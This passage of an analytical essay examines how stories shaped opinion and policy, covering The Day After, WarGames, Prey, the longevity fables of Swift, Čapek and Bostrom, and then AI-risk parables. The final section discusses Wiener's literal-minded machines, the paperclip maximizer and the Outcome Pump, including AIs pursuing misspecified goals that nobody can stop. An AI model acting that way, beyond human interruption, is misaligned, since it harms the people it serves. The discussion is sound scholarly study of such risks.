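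None of this evidence separates the effect of the fable from that of the 300 pages after it. The closest comparison is a 1964 book by Robert Rudd, who reached the same conclusions but wrote for scientists. Carson's critics mostly ignored him, as one of her defenders complained at the time. But Rudd was much less famous than Carson, who already had a bestseller about the sea, and he published two years after her. In favourable reviews of *Silent Spring*, journalists most often quoted the passage in which Carson says she does not want to abolish insecticides.

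### One hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It follows a doctor and a farming family planning a wedding. The groom burns to death on his way to the bride, squatters kill her father, and by the end she and the doctor are dying of radiation sickness. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million.

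Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and staffed telephone lines. One of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared she was right, and William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

Both sides were mistaken about the effect of *The Day After*. For *Before and After The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll, probably the same one, found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. *Time* reported a poll in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching the film and were more supportive of President Ronald Reagan's nuclear policy. The hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

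One of the researchers, William Adams, got much the same result in 1987 with *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. Before it aired, 45% of his sample said the United States spent too much on its military, and afterwards 42% of those who had watched it did, according to the think tank EPPC (1987).

The freeze had little support left to gain, since some polls showed eight in ten Americans already in favour by 1982. About as many suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat on such a treaty, and the film, which showed burnt farms in Kansas, did not address that suspicion. The White House communications director, David Gergen, complained that the film ignored the more important question of how to prevent a nuclear war. Secretary of State George Shultz, interviewed on ABC right after the broadcast, said it showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that American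 policy had rested on this for decades. Supporters of a freeze and supporters of more missiles could both agree with him. The film did rebut one claim, by a defence official named Thomas Jones, that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

A television news programme followed two families who already held opposing views on nuclear weapons. Gene Levy, who supported nuclear deterrence, said the film was propaganda and had not changed his opinion. The Bartons, who wanted a freeze, called it a slap in the face for people who had been complacent. Neither family could name a part of the film they agreed or disagreed with.

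Researchers who asked about something other than policy did find changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. They also had less faith that they could help prevent it, yet more of them said they intended to do something against it, especially those who had watched.

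Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. This makes the film's own effect hard to measure, because those people would normally serve as the comparison group. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute the changes among non-viewers to the enormous publicity around the film, which is plausible, but other news from a tense month could also be part of the explanation. An intention to act also does not always lead to action. In a master's thesis, Powell shows that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

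Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, describes how Reagan asked for a screening of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, a month before the broadcast, despite his chief of staff's objections. Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig believes the film helped turn him towards a safer policy.

But Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. According to Overpeck, he sped up research on missile defence and went ahead with putting new missiles in Europe, and the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Two days after the broadcast he said in public that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". More than a year passed before the two governments resumed arms talks, and other events could also have sobered him. That September the Soviet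 air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. The film clearly upset Reagan, but like the Levys and the Bartons, he fitted it to a view he already held.

### A president asks about WarGames

Earlier that year, the film *WarGames* had a more traceable effect on Reagan. In it, a teenager uses a home computer and a modem to break into the system that controls America's nuclear missiles, and almost starts a war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

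According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it, and a week later he told the president that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and fifteen months after asking his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

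New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The film's influence is hard to doubt, since Reagan retold its plot just before he asked his question. It is less certain that the directive depended on the film. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, people inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had been warning about such break-ins for some time. They might eventually have got a hearing anyway, but the film probably got them one sooner, and from Reagan, who was best placed to act.

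Bill Clinton asked much the same question about *The Cobra Event*, but his experts had to guess about a virus that did not exist and terrorists who might never want it. Vessey's staff could check whether an outsider could get into real computers. From then on, the case for action rested on what they had found and did not depend on the merits of *WarGames*.

The film gave no guidance on what to do, however. Reagan's remedy, NSDD-145, put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's information systems. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency that power over Americans, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 limited the agency's role to military computers. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* reports that legislators had also seen clips of the film at hearings on computer security.

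These cases are weak evidence that officials are easier to persuade than the public. A directive followed after Reagan watched *WarGames*, and support for a nuclear freeze did not change after tens of millions of people watched *The Day After*. But pollsters count all viewers, including those who were bored, while historians tend to write about the films a president acted on and have little reason to mention the ones he saw at Camp David and forgot.

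Reagan's reactions suggest a better explanation. He had held firm views on nuclear deterrence for years, but he seems to have thought little about computer security before he saw *WarGames*. He could also have a general find the answer, whereas a worried viewer in Houston could join a campaign or write to a newspaper but could not order a study of the Pentagon's computers.

### Prey and the nanotechnology surveys

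Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Most Americans knew little about it when Michael Crichton published *Prey* (2002), a thriller in which a swarm of tiny self-reproducing machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. If stories work best on people who have not made up their minds, nanotechnology should have been an ideal subject. Some of the field's supporters worried that such stories would turn the public against their research.

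In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, of North Carolina State University, reported a telephone survey of 1,536 adults. Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public* describes the sample as nationally representative. Eighty per cent said they were not worried about nanotechnology, and about 70 per cent were somewhat or very hopeful, according to The Washington Times (2004). Few respondents feared runaway swarms. Far more worried about losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices or jobs to new industries.

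*Prey* had not frightened the country as a whole, but it could still have frightened its readers. Even a bestseller reaches only a small part of the population, so an average over all adults would hide the effect. Comparing readers with other people is a better test, but readers choose their own books, just as the science fiction viewers chose their films.

*Public Perception*, a chapter on nanotechnology's public image, dismisses the scare stories as "simply a sideshow". It groups Crichton with the engineer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned about self-replicating machines in non-fiction, and argues that most Americans can enjoy a Hollywood disaster film without believing it. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan was more concerned. In a survey described by the Nanotechnology Project, he found that people who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology still had an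 immediate emotional reaction to it, and that their opinions divided along cultural lines as they learned more. If Kahan is right, people with no opinion on a new technology are harder to persuade than they seem, because they already hold the values that will determine how they judge it.

### Thirty years of cyber disasters

In the early 1990s RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took the title of ABC's film, "the day after", as the name of a method for planning exercises. It has since used the method for AI scenarios, including one about a robot insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on in *Infinite Potential*. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after an AI catastrophe and hurrying to brief members of Congress. The companies thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack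 and would come within six to twelve months.

In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that cyber policy has been following this script for thirty years and that it has failed. In the script, disaster is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the story frightens it into acting first. Lawson lists earlier versions, some of them secret exercises and others television programmes. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran crippled its neighbours and the United States with cyberattacks. In the real war with Iran in 2026, he writes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also suspects that some of these exercises are a kind of marketing, in which a company tells legislators the story it wants them to hear. He still considers emergency planning important.

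Some of the older cases support him. *The Day After* did not cause the panic that people expected. NSDD-145 is a fair example of a hasty remedy that was prompted by a frightening story and then undone by Congress.

But NSDD-145 also shows that a story can get Washington to act without a disaster. Washington acted before a disaster again on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the order set up a voluntary 30-day government review of the most capable models before release and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. This counts against the claim in the script that only a catastrophe will make the government act. It is weaker evidence against Lawson, because the review is voluntary and officials may have been responding to what AI systems could already do rather than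 to a scenario.

The best answer to Lawson is that a run of false alarms is a reason to distrust the people who raised them, especially when they give dates, but it doesn't show whether the next alarm is false. That depends on what attackers can do now and how well banks and power companies can defend themselves. Much of this can be tested. A senator who hears a company's scenario can ask what Reagan asked about *WarGames*, and have someone with no financial interest in the answer investigate.

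## Stories for and against longer life: the Struldbruggs, the Makropulos case and the dragon

Nobody can yet check what it is like to live for 300 years the way a senator who doubts a cyberattack scenario can have someone test the computers. People were telling stories about very long lives well before anyone had a serious plan for slowing aging, and the moral of most of the old stories is that people should accept death. Bostrom wrote his dragon fable to argue against that view.

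### Tithonus and the Struldbruggs

In Greek myth the dawn goddess Eos falls in love with Tithonus, a Trojan prince, and asks Zeus to make him immortal. She forgets to ask for lasting youth. In the *Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite* he grows so old that he cannot move his limbs, and she shuts him in a room where he babbles endlessly.

Jonathan Swift worked the idea out in more detail in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). In the kingdom of Luggnagg, a few babies are born with a red spot above the left eyebrow, a sign that they will never die. Gulliver is overjoyed to hear of them and says he would spend such a life getting rich and then learning everything. His hosts tell him that these people, the Struldbruggs, go on aging like everybody else. By 80 they are peevish, vain and incapable of friendship, and they envy the young for their vices and the old for dying. From then on they are legally dead, and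 their heirs inherit their property. The king jokes that Gulliver should take a couple of them home to arm his countrymen against the fear of death.

Swift used the Struldbruggs in much the same way. But neither Tithonus nor the Struldbruggs get any extra years of health, so their stories are only a warning against living longer while growing ever frailer. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for treatments against aging, calls it the "Tithonus error" to assume that a longer life must mean a longer frailty. The mistake is understandable, since medicine can already keep very ill people alive for years. A drug that slowed aging would have to work differently, by delaying the decline that makes old people both frail and likely to die.

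### Elina Makropulos and the tedium of living forever

In a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir and lived for more than three centuries without growing old or frail. She is a famous singer, but everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies. Leoš Janáček turned the play into an opera, which companies still perform. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, points out that he cut the characters' debate and tried to make Elina more sympathetic. Opera audiences therefore see her boredom but hear much less of the argument.

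The English philosopher Bernard Williams supplied an argument of his own in a 1972 lecture, published the next year. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct it. Williams starts from a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one you have only on the assumption that you will be alive, like the desire for oxygen. A categorical desire gives you a reason to be alive in the first place, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your children grow up. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

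1. Given enough time, you will satisfy every categorical desire you now have or lose interest in it.
2. After that, you will either have no categorical desires and be intolerably bored, or have acquired new and quite different ones.
3. If you are intolerably bored, you have no reason to go on living.
4. If your desires are all different, you will have changed so much that you have no reason now to want that person's life.
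5. So you have no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

Step 4 is the least obvious. Pereira and Timmerman support it with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In it, you are 20 and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would also change your personality completely, so that you would come to love music you now despise and lose touch with your closest friends. They expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

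Elina's story adds little to Williams's argument. Čapek invented her boredom, so it shows at most that such boredom is possible, but Williams needed to show that everyone who lived long enough would end up like her. He said that her trouble did not come from an unusually gloomy character, but he had to defend that with his claims about desire, and the play is no evidence for them.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, attacks step 1. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want once or a few times, from repeatable ones. Someone who has solved a mathematical proof has little reason to solve it again. But people happily return to a favourite song or to New Year's fireworks, and if they space such pleasures out well, the pleasures need never run out. Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and still finds unseen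 ones, but none new in a way that could engage him. Nobody has lived long enough to settle the disagreement, but Kagan's art viewer seems to have made the mistake Fischer warns about, taking one pleasure in an enormous dose.

David Benatar's objection to step 4 is harder to answer. A child who wants to play professional football may find it baffling, even alienating, to hear that he will become a philosopher. By Williams's reasoning, that child would have no reason to grow up. If he does have a reason, it is hard to see why a 30-year-old would have no reason to live another 300 years, changing just as gradually.

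Gorman thinks the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, although some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How bad that bet is depends on whether you can withdraw from it, as Elina could by refusing the next dose. Most people would find the bet more attractive if they could call it off after a few pleasant centuries.

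Elina Makropulos had lived for three centuries, so even if Williams was right about an endless life, he gave no reason to turn down medicine that offered a healthy 120 or 150 years. Yet a writer in Cryonics (1991), a magazine for people who hope doctors will one day revive the frozen dead, counted him among philosophers who are "apologists for death". Bostrom uses a similar word, "deathist", for stories that encourage people to accept aging.

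### The dragon-tyrant

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), a dragon taller than the largest cathedral rules a planet. Every evening the people must deliver ten thousand men and women to its mountain for it to eat. Priests, warriors and chemists try to kill it and fail, and eventually everyone stops trying. The victims are always old. Some orators promise a life after death, and others say that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. As the dragon grows, it demands first 80,000 people a day and then 100,000. The king builds a railway to carry them and hires registrars, collectors and comforters, until spending on the dragon takes up one seventh of the economy.

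A lone sage predicts that technology will one day kill the dragon, and the king's scholars dismiss the idea. Decades later, a researcher shows that a new composite material can pierce a dragon scale. Engineers calculate that a big enough missile would kill the dragon, and they petition the king for money. He is away hunting a tiger that has killed one farmer. Their second petition reaches him at budget time, but he leaves to deal with a plague of rattlesnakes before he gets to it. The petition ends up in a cabinet in the castle basement. The petitioners then take their case to the public, and the king agrees to an open hearing.

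The chief scientist explains the plan at the hearing and warns that she cannot guarantee success. The king's adviser for morality answers that wanting to escape the dragon is presumptuous and debasing. Then a small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and says he wants his granny back. The crowd and the king take his side. The work lasts twelve years. Just before the launch, a young man begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it, but the king refuses for fear of disturbing the dragon. The missile kills the dragon. During the celebrations, the king asks in a broken voice why they started so late, and learns that the young man was the boy at the hearing.

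The *Journal of Medical Ethics* accepted Bostrom's fable on 29 April 2004 and published it exactly a year later. The fable was already circulating by June 2004, when Holm (2004) responded to it in *Slaying the dragon of the ages*, a letter to the journal. A line on Bostrom's website dates the fable to 2002, with a first version in 2001. Somebody probably copied that line by mistake from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where it belongs, since it appears there with the same journal and issue number.

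### What the dragon and the trains stand for

Bostrom explains much of the mapping in a commentary after the story, and readers can easily fill in the rest.

| In the fable | In the world |
|---|---|
| The dragon | Aging |
| The tribute of 100,000 people a day | Deaths from aging, about 70 a minute by Bostrom's estimate |
| The railway and its staff | Care that manages the damage and leaves the cause alone |
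| One seventh of the economy | The share of its output that the United States spent on health care |
| The tiger and the rattlesnakes | Smaller dangers that get attention first |
| The material that pierces a scale | A first convincing demonstration that aging can be beaten |
| The missile | A cure for aging |
| The adviser for morality | Kass and others who defend a limited life |
| The boy | Anyone who states the loss plainly |

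The fable's weakest parallel is between the railway and health care. The railway only delivers its passengers to be eaten, whereas hospitals send most of their patients home. The seventh of the American economy spent on health care also pays for births, broken legs and sick children. Bostrom complained that governments fund care and research on single diseases while neglecting the aging process that underlies many of them. He may well be right, but a reader who pictures a cancer ward as a train to the dragon will think worse of the ward than it deserves.

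Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have obvious and compelling reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that our situation with aging is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning that it has the same structure in every way that matters morally. He concludes that we have compelling reasons to get rid of aging.

Hardly anyone will deny the first premise, so the dispute is about the second. Like Nathan's argument to David, this is an argument for a judgement, so the dragon can be fanciful as long as no difference between it and aging weakens the case for action. Bostrom also hints at a prediction. The king's scholars reason that nobody will ever kill the dragon because everyone so far has failed, and Bostrom asks whether people are making the same mistake about aging. He is right that past failure does not prove a thing impossible. But the missile works only because he wrote the story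 that way, so its success is not evidence of how likely a cure for aging is.

### The price of twelve years

By the time of the launch, the dragon is eating 100,000 people a day. At that rate, it would eat about 438 million people (100,000 × 365 × 12) over the twelve years of the project. If the king had started five years earlier, about 180 million of them would have lived. Bostrom makes the same kind of calculation about the real world in his commentary. At 70 deaths a minute, if a cure took 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than lived in Canada. Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a notice on an advocacy site, attributes fifty million deaths to each year of delay, nearly as many as the total number of people who died each year when the fable came out.

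These totals hold only if the missile is certain to hit. Suppose instead that a research programme has a one in ten chance of leading to a cure, and that starting it twelve years late delays any cure by twelve years. The expected loss from the delay is then a tenth of 438 million lives, or about 44 million. If the cure also depends on instruments that other people have yet to invent, so that starting twelve years earlier would bring it only three years closer, the expected loss falls to about 11 million.

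Eleven million lives would still justify a lot of spending. But when the odds are uncertain, it matters what else the money could do. Bostrom's king neglects the missile to deal with one tiger and some snakes, which is an indefensible choice. A real health minister might have to choose between research on aging and vaccines that will certainly save children this year. She can't decide without estimating how likely the research is to succeed, and the fable doesn't help her do that.

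Bostrom wrote in the commentary that scientists did not agree on when or how anyone might halt aging, or even on whether it was possible in principle. He placed humanity somewhere between the sage's prediction and the piercing of the first scale. In the story, nobody petitions the king until after that, so the neglect that makes him look so foolish comes later than the stage Bostrom thought we had reached. A king who turned down the sage would have been much less obviously to blame. To fit our position, people in the story would have to petition for research on materials before they could even scratch the dragon.

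The plot also gives readers hindsight. Because they know that the missile works, every earlier hesitation looks like negligence. If it had missed, the decision to build it would have been just as sensible, but the king's last speech would have had to be very different. The shorter version that Bostrom published in the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 2012 contains even less doubt, because it leaves out the scientist's warning about guarantees and an accident in which a stray test missile kills several hundred people at a hospital.

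Bostrom does let the king weigh one risk. A week before the planned date, the scientist says that everything is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, during which about 146 million people would die. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if another week of checks cuts the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. The king thinks for almost an hour and tells her to check everything again, so even in a story about the terrible harm of delay, a sympathetic character chooses a short one.

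### Trains that keep running

Holm, a bioethicist, enjoyed the fable and agreed with much of the commentary, but the ending troubled him. He wrote that killing the dragon would take treatments that made people immortal, and Bostrom had given reason to hope only for treatments that made them live longer. With those, trains would still go up the mountain, but there would be fewer. He suspected that current research would lead to "an anorexic tablet for dragons" and not to a missile.

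The arithmetic supports him. In a population of steady size, yearly deaths equal the population divided by the average lifespan, so doubling that lifespan from 80 to 160 years would halve the deaths, and with them the number of trains. Even a complete cure for aging would not stop the trains, because people would still die in accidents, murders and epidemics. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, roughly that of a young American adult, people would live about a thousand years on average.

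This changes what it means to save 438 million people. They would all die later of something else, so the benefit should be measured in the healthy years they gain. That number could still be enormous. Ten more healthy years for each of the 100,000 people who die of aging in a single day would add up to a million years of healthy life. Holm's point weakens the fable's last scene more than Bostrom's conclusion, because in the commentary Bostrom asks only for longer health and calls extra years of "sickness and debility" pointless.

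That comment brings back a problem that Bostrom had removed from the story. The old people in the kingdom are as vigorous and healthy as the young, and some are wiser, so killing the dragon gives them more of the same life. Real people who die of aging have usually been declining for years, and a treatment that postponed their deaths but not their decline would turn them into Struldbruggs. This difference partly helps Bostrom's argument, because aging takes people's strength as well as their lives and is in that respect worse than the dragon. But it also makes success harder to recognise. Everyone can see that a dragon is dead, whereas doctors might need decades to find out whether the years a drug added were healthy ones.

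Aging also happens inside our own bodies, while the dragon is an outside enemy. This difference doesn't change how bad death is, because the boy loses his grandmother either way. It also isn't a reason to leave aging untreated, since we treat cancer, which comes from the body's own cells. The difference matters more for safety, because the king can fire a missile at a distant mountain without altering the people watching, but a treatment for aging would have to be given to healthy people, perhaps for decades, before anyone knew its long-term effects.

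Representing aging as a dragon also affects how the fable portrays people who think that aging gives a human life its shape. They seem ridiculous in the fable because nobody could think that about a dragon.

### Kass and the adviser for morality

The king's adviser tells the hearing that everyone is better off with a limited life, whether or not they realise it. The Stream's *how terribly strange to be seventy* quotes an almost identical sentence by Kass, who had opened his bioethics council with Hawthorne's story about a fatal attempt at perfection. Bostrom writes that the adviser's phrases come "mostly verbatim" from real people, and his note refers readers to an essay by Kass (2003) on biotechnology and the pursuit of perfection.

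The adviser then concludes that human nature finds its noble fulfilment only in being eaten. Kass never put it like that, and he had reasons that Bostrom leaves out of the adviser's speech. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things and named after the Jewish toast "to life", he began by agreeing that life is good and death is bad. But he thought the desire for more years has no natural stopping point, so granting some would only make people want more. He argued that people take their lives seriously because they know their days are numbered. He also thought that courage and sacrifice are possible only for people who can lose their lives, and that each generation has to make room for its children.

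Some of these claims have good answers. People who did not age could still die at any time, and a firefighter with 500 healthy years ahead of her would be risking more than one with 40. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* quotes the ethicist Daniel Callahan, who doubted the claim about seriousness. At 75 he had not found that the prospect of death made him think harder about life, and he did not believe that anyone's humanity depends on how long they live. One man's experience is weak evidence, but so is Kass's opposite impression. The point about generations is harder to dismiss, because it concerns people other than those who want to live longer.

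The fable contains none of this exchange. Bostrom writes that the adviser's phrases were so eloquent that listeners sensed deep thoughts behind them, "although nobody could quite grasp what they were". A reader who hasn't read Kass's essay will assume that there was nothing to grasp. Substituting "dragon" for "aging" in a speech is still a fair test of it. If a defence of death works equally well as a defence of being eaten by a monster, the defender has to say what makes aging different. Kass could reply that growing old is part of the course of a human life and being devoured is not. He would then have to explain why that makes aging good when toothache, which is also part of life, is not.

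Bostrom's use of the boy's speech is oddly close to Kass's method. Kass trusted the shudder that people feel at a story about cloning or perfection, even when they can't explain it. Bostrom has a crowd trust a crying child over an eloquent official, and praises the boy's testimony as inarticulate but honest. The boy has the stronger case because he can name the harm. His grandmother died before she could teach him to bake gingerbread. But his grief proves only that her death was bad for them both. The people at the hearing also had to consider whether the missile would work and what would happen afterwards, and the boy knew no more about those questions than anyone else.

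### Births, fairness and a king who never dies

In Bostrom's fable, couples have a dozen children to replace the people the dragon eats. Once it is dead, the population will grow very fast unless they have fewer. Bostrom admits the problem in his commentary and suggests that people may learn to have children later and less often, use technology to support larger numbers, or eventually settle in space. Ordinary couples can do only the first of these on their own. But a steady population with few deaths also has few births, which Kass would consider a loss.

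The missile that kills the dragon benefits rich and poor equally and at the same moment. If a treatment for ageing is expensive, however, the rich will live longer first, and perhaps for a long time only they will. Bostrom mentions that wealthy citizens could bribe the collectors for a short reprieve, so life under the dragon was not quite fair either. Unequal access is a strong argument for subsidising a treatment but a weaker one against developing it, since few people would ban a cancer drug because some countries cannot yet afford it.

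Swift recognized a political problem with immortality. The law of Luggnagg declares Struldbruggs dead at 80 because they would otherwise come to own the whole nation and take over its government. In Bostrom's kingdom the dragon limits how long anyone can rule, because by constitutional law not even the king can indefinitely put off his turn to be eaten. When the dragon dies, the crowd chants "Long live the king!", and he may now live and rule for a long time. He is a reformed and likeable king by then, but the next ruler whose reign has no natural end might be a dictator.

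Bostrom replies that social orders exist for the benefit of people, and that saving people's lives is usually good for them. He expects the freed kingdom to face serious challenges, and its king admits that they have "some reorganization to do". If aging had never existed, hardly anyone would propose introducing it to get rid of old senators when they could limit terms of office instead. A defender of Kass may correctly say that declining to develop a treatment is not the same as killing people. But people would still die, and the defender would still have to show that term limits, taxes and later births would not be enough.

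### Readers and viewers

Bostrom's website lists translations of the fable into 19 languages, from Arabic to Turkish. James Hughes, who had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) with Bostrom, read it aloud in a December 2004 broadcast, which is available with IEET's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2004). Danaylov (2013) shared a ten-minute animated version. The best-known adaptation is a 13-minute animation that the YouTube creator CGP Grey released on 24 April 2018. The Next Web's *To hell with aging* (2018) recommended it the same day.

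Translations and videos show that people liked the fable enough to pass it on, but not how many viewers changed their minds. Some of those who spread it, such as Hughes and the writers at Fight Aging!, already agreed with Bostrom. CGP Grey's audience was probably more mixed, since his other videos cover subjects such as geography, but his viewers may have enjoyed the story without changing their views on aging.

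Advocates of longer life believe they face a reluctant public. Fight Aging!'s *An Animated Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* complains that most people, if asked, gladly say they have no interest in living longer, though they would no doubt use life-extending treatments if any existed. This is a campaigner's impression rather than a poll result, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is.

Some of the reluctance campaigners meet may come from the Tithonus error. Someone who imagines thirty extra years in a nursing home has good reason to turn them down, and might answer differently if the extra years were healthy. Bostrom's dragon story would do little to reassure such a person, because the old people in its kingdom are still vigorous when the collectors come for them, and the missile does nothing to prevent frailty. A trial in which treated patients of 85 could still climb the stairs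 would be more convincing.

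## Wishes, paperclips and sparrows: parables in the argument about AI, 1960 to 2025

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener recalls a dinner where doctors talked about ending death from old age. The idea frightened him, because doctors would then have to decide when almost every patient died. He asks whether anyone who left such decisions to a machine could trust it more than the couple in W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" could trust the talisman they asked for £200.

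Wiener had been using that story to warn about machines since 1960. Writers who fear advanced AI have told versions of it ever since, and many people know their argument mainly through these stories.

### Literal-minded magic

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought people could eventually work out what a learning machine was doing, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

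He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, a lazy boy who enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know how to stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the factory sends the father exactly £200 as consolation.

Wiener concluded that magic in such tales works literally and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to do the same. A machine told to win a war game would win by the rules, even if its own side died out, unless its programmers had defined victory to include survival. In a milder example, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

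Some of the tales fit the claim badly. Wiener also listed the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie from a jar, but that genie wants to kill him and doesn't misread a wish. A holy man enchanted the monkey's paw to prove that defying fate is foolish, so the paw may grant wishes cruelly rather than literally. The bottle factory is a better example because nobody in it means the owner any harm.

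Wiener argued that a machine's purpose has to be exactly right when people cannot interfere after starting it, because the machine acts too fast or its actions cannot be undone. Later storytellers often left out this condition. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. The owner of a bottle factory could normally look in after a week and stop the line, so he would go bankrupt only if he stayed away. But Wiener warned against relying on "failsafe" devices, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

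### The paperclip maker

Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form two years before he published his dragon fable. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

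The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment with hardly any plot. Bostrom used it twice in the same paper, first to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and later as an example of what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing a machine's goals. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips are a good choice because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal arouses no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

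The paperclip maker is a fair reply to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise and kind, because one coherent counterexample is enough. As a warning about real projects, it also depends on the assumptions that developers would give a machine one goal with no upper limit, that they would miss the mistake in testing, and that nobody could stop the machine afterwards. Bostrom argued for the last assumption because he thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence might have no rival.

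In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out the real intention behind their request, an option the paperclip story doesn't allow for. He concluded that the overall risk to humanity would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", since it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

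The premise about a single goal looks weaker now than it did in 2003. Companies that make chatbots train a program to predict text and then adjust it with examples and ratings of its answers, rather than typing in a top goal. An overriding goal like the paperclip maker's would have to develop by accident during that training, which is possible but a different mistake from the one Bostrom described.

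### The mother in the burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its owner specified occurs. In the story, you are in a wheelchair and your mother is inside a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The result is a future in which the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

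If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every correction leaves another disaster possible, because you care about her life, her health, her state of mind, the family dog and countless other things you never thought to mention. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The strangeness of the pump's solution depends on how strongly it favours some outcomes over others. Each future's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the chance that the pump lets it stand. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters will carry your mother 50 metres away, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 200 metres. The rescue starts out 100,000 times more likely, so the explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the pump favours 200 metres over 50 by more than 100,000 to 1.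 If the pump instead accepted all distances over 30 metres equally, you would almost certainly get the firefighters.

The story therefore depends on the unstated premise that the wisher asks for as much as possible of something. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a quantity that depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values. Modest requests reduce this danger when there is an ordinary way to fulfil them. Modesty helps less when the request is for something that has never happened, such as a cure for every cancer by Friday, because every way of achieving it may be strange.

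### King Midas and the off-switch

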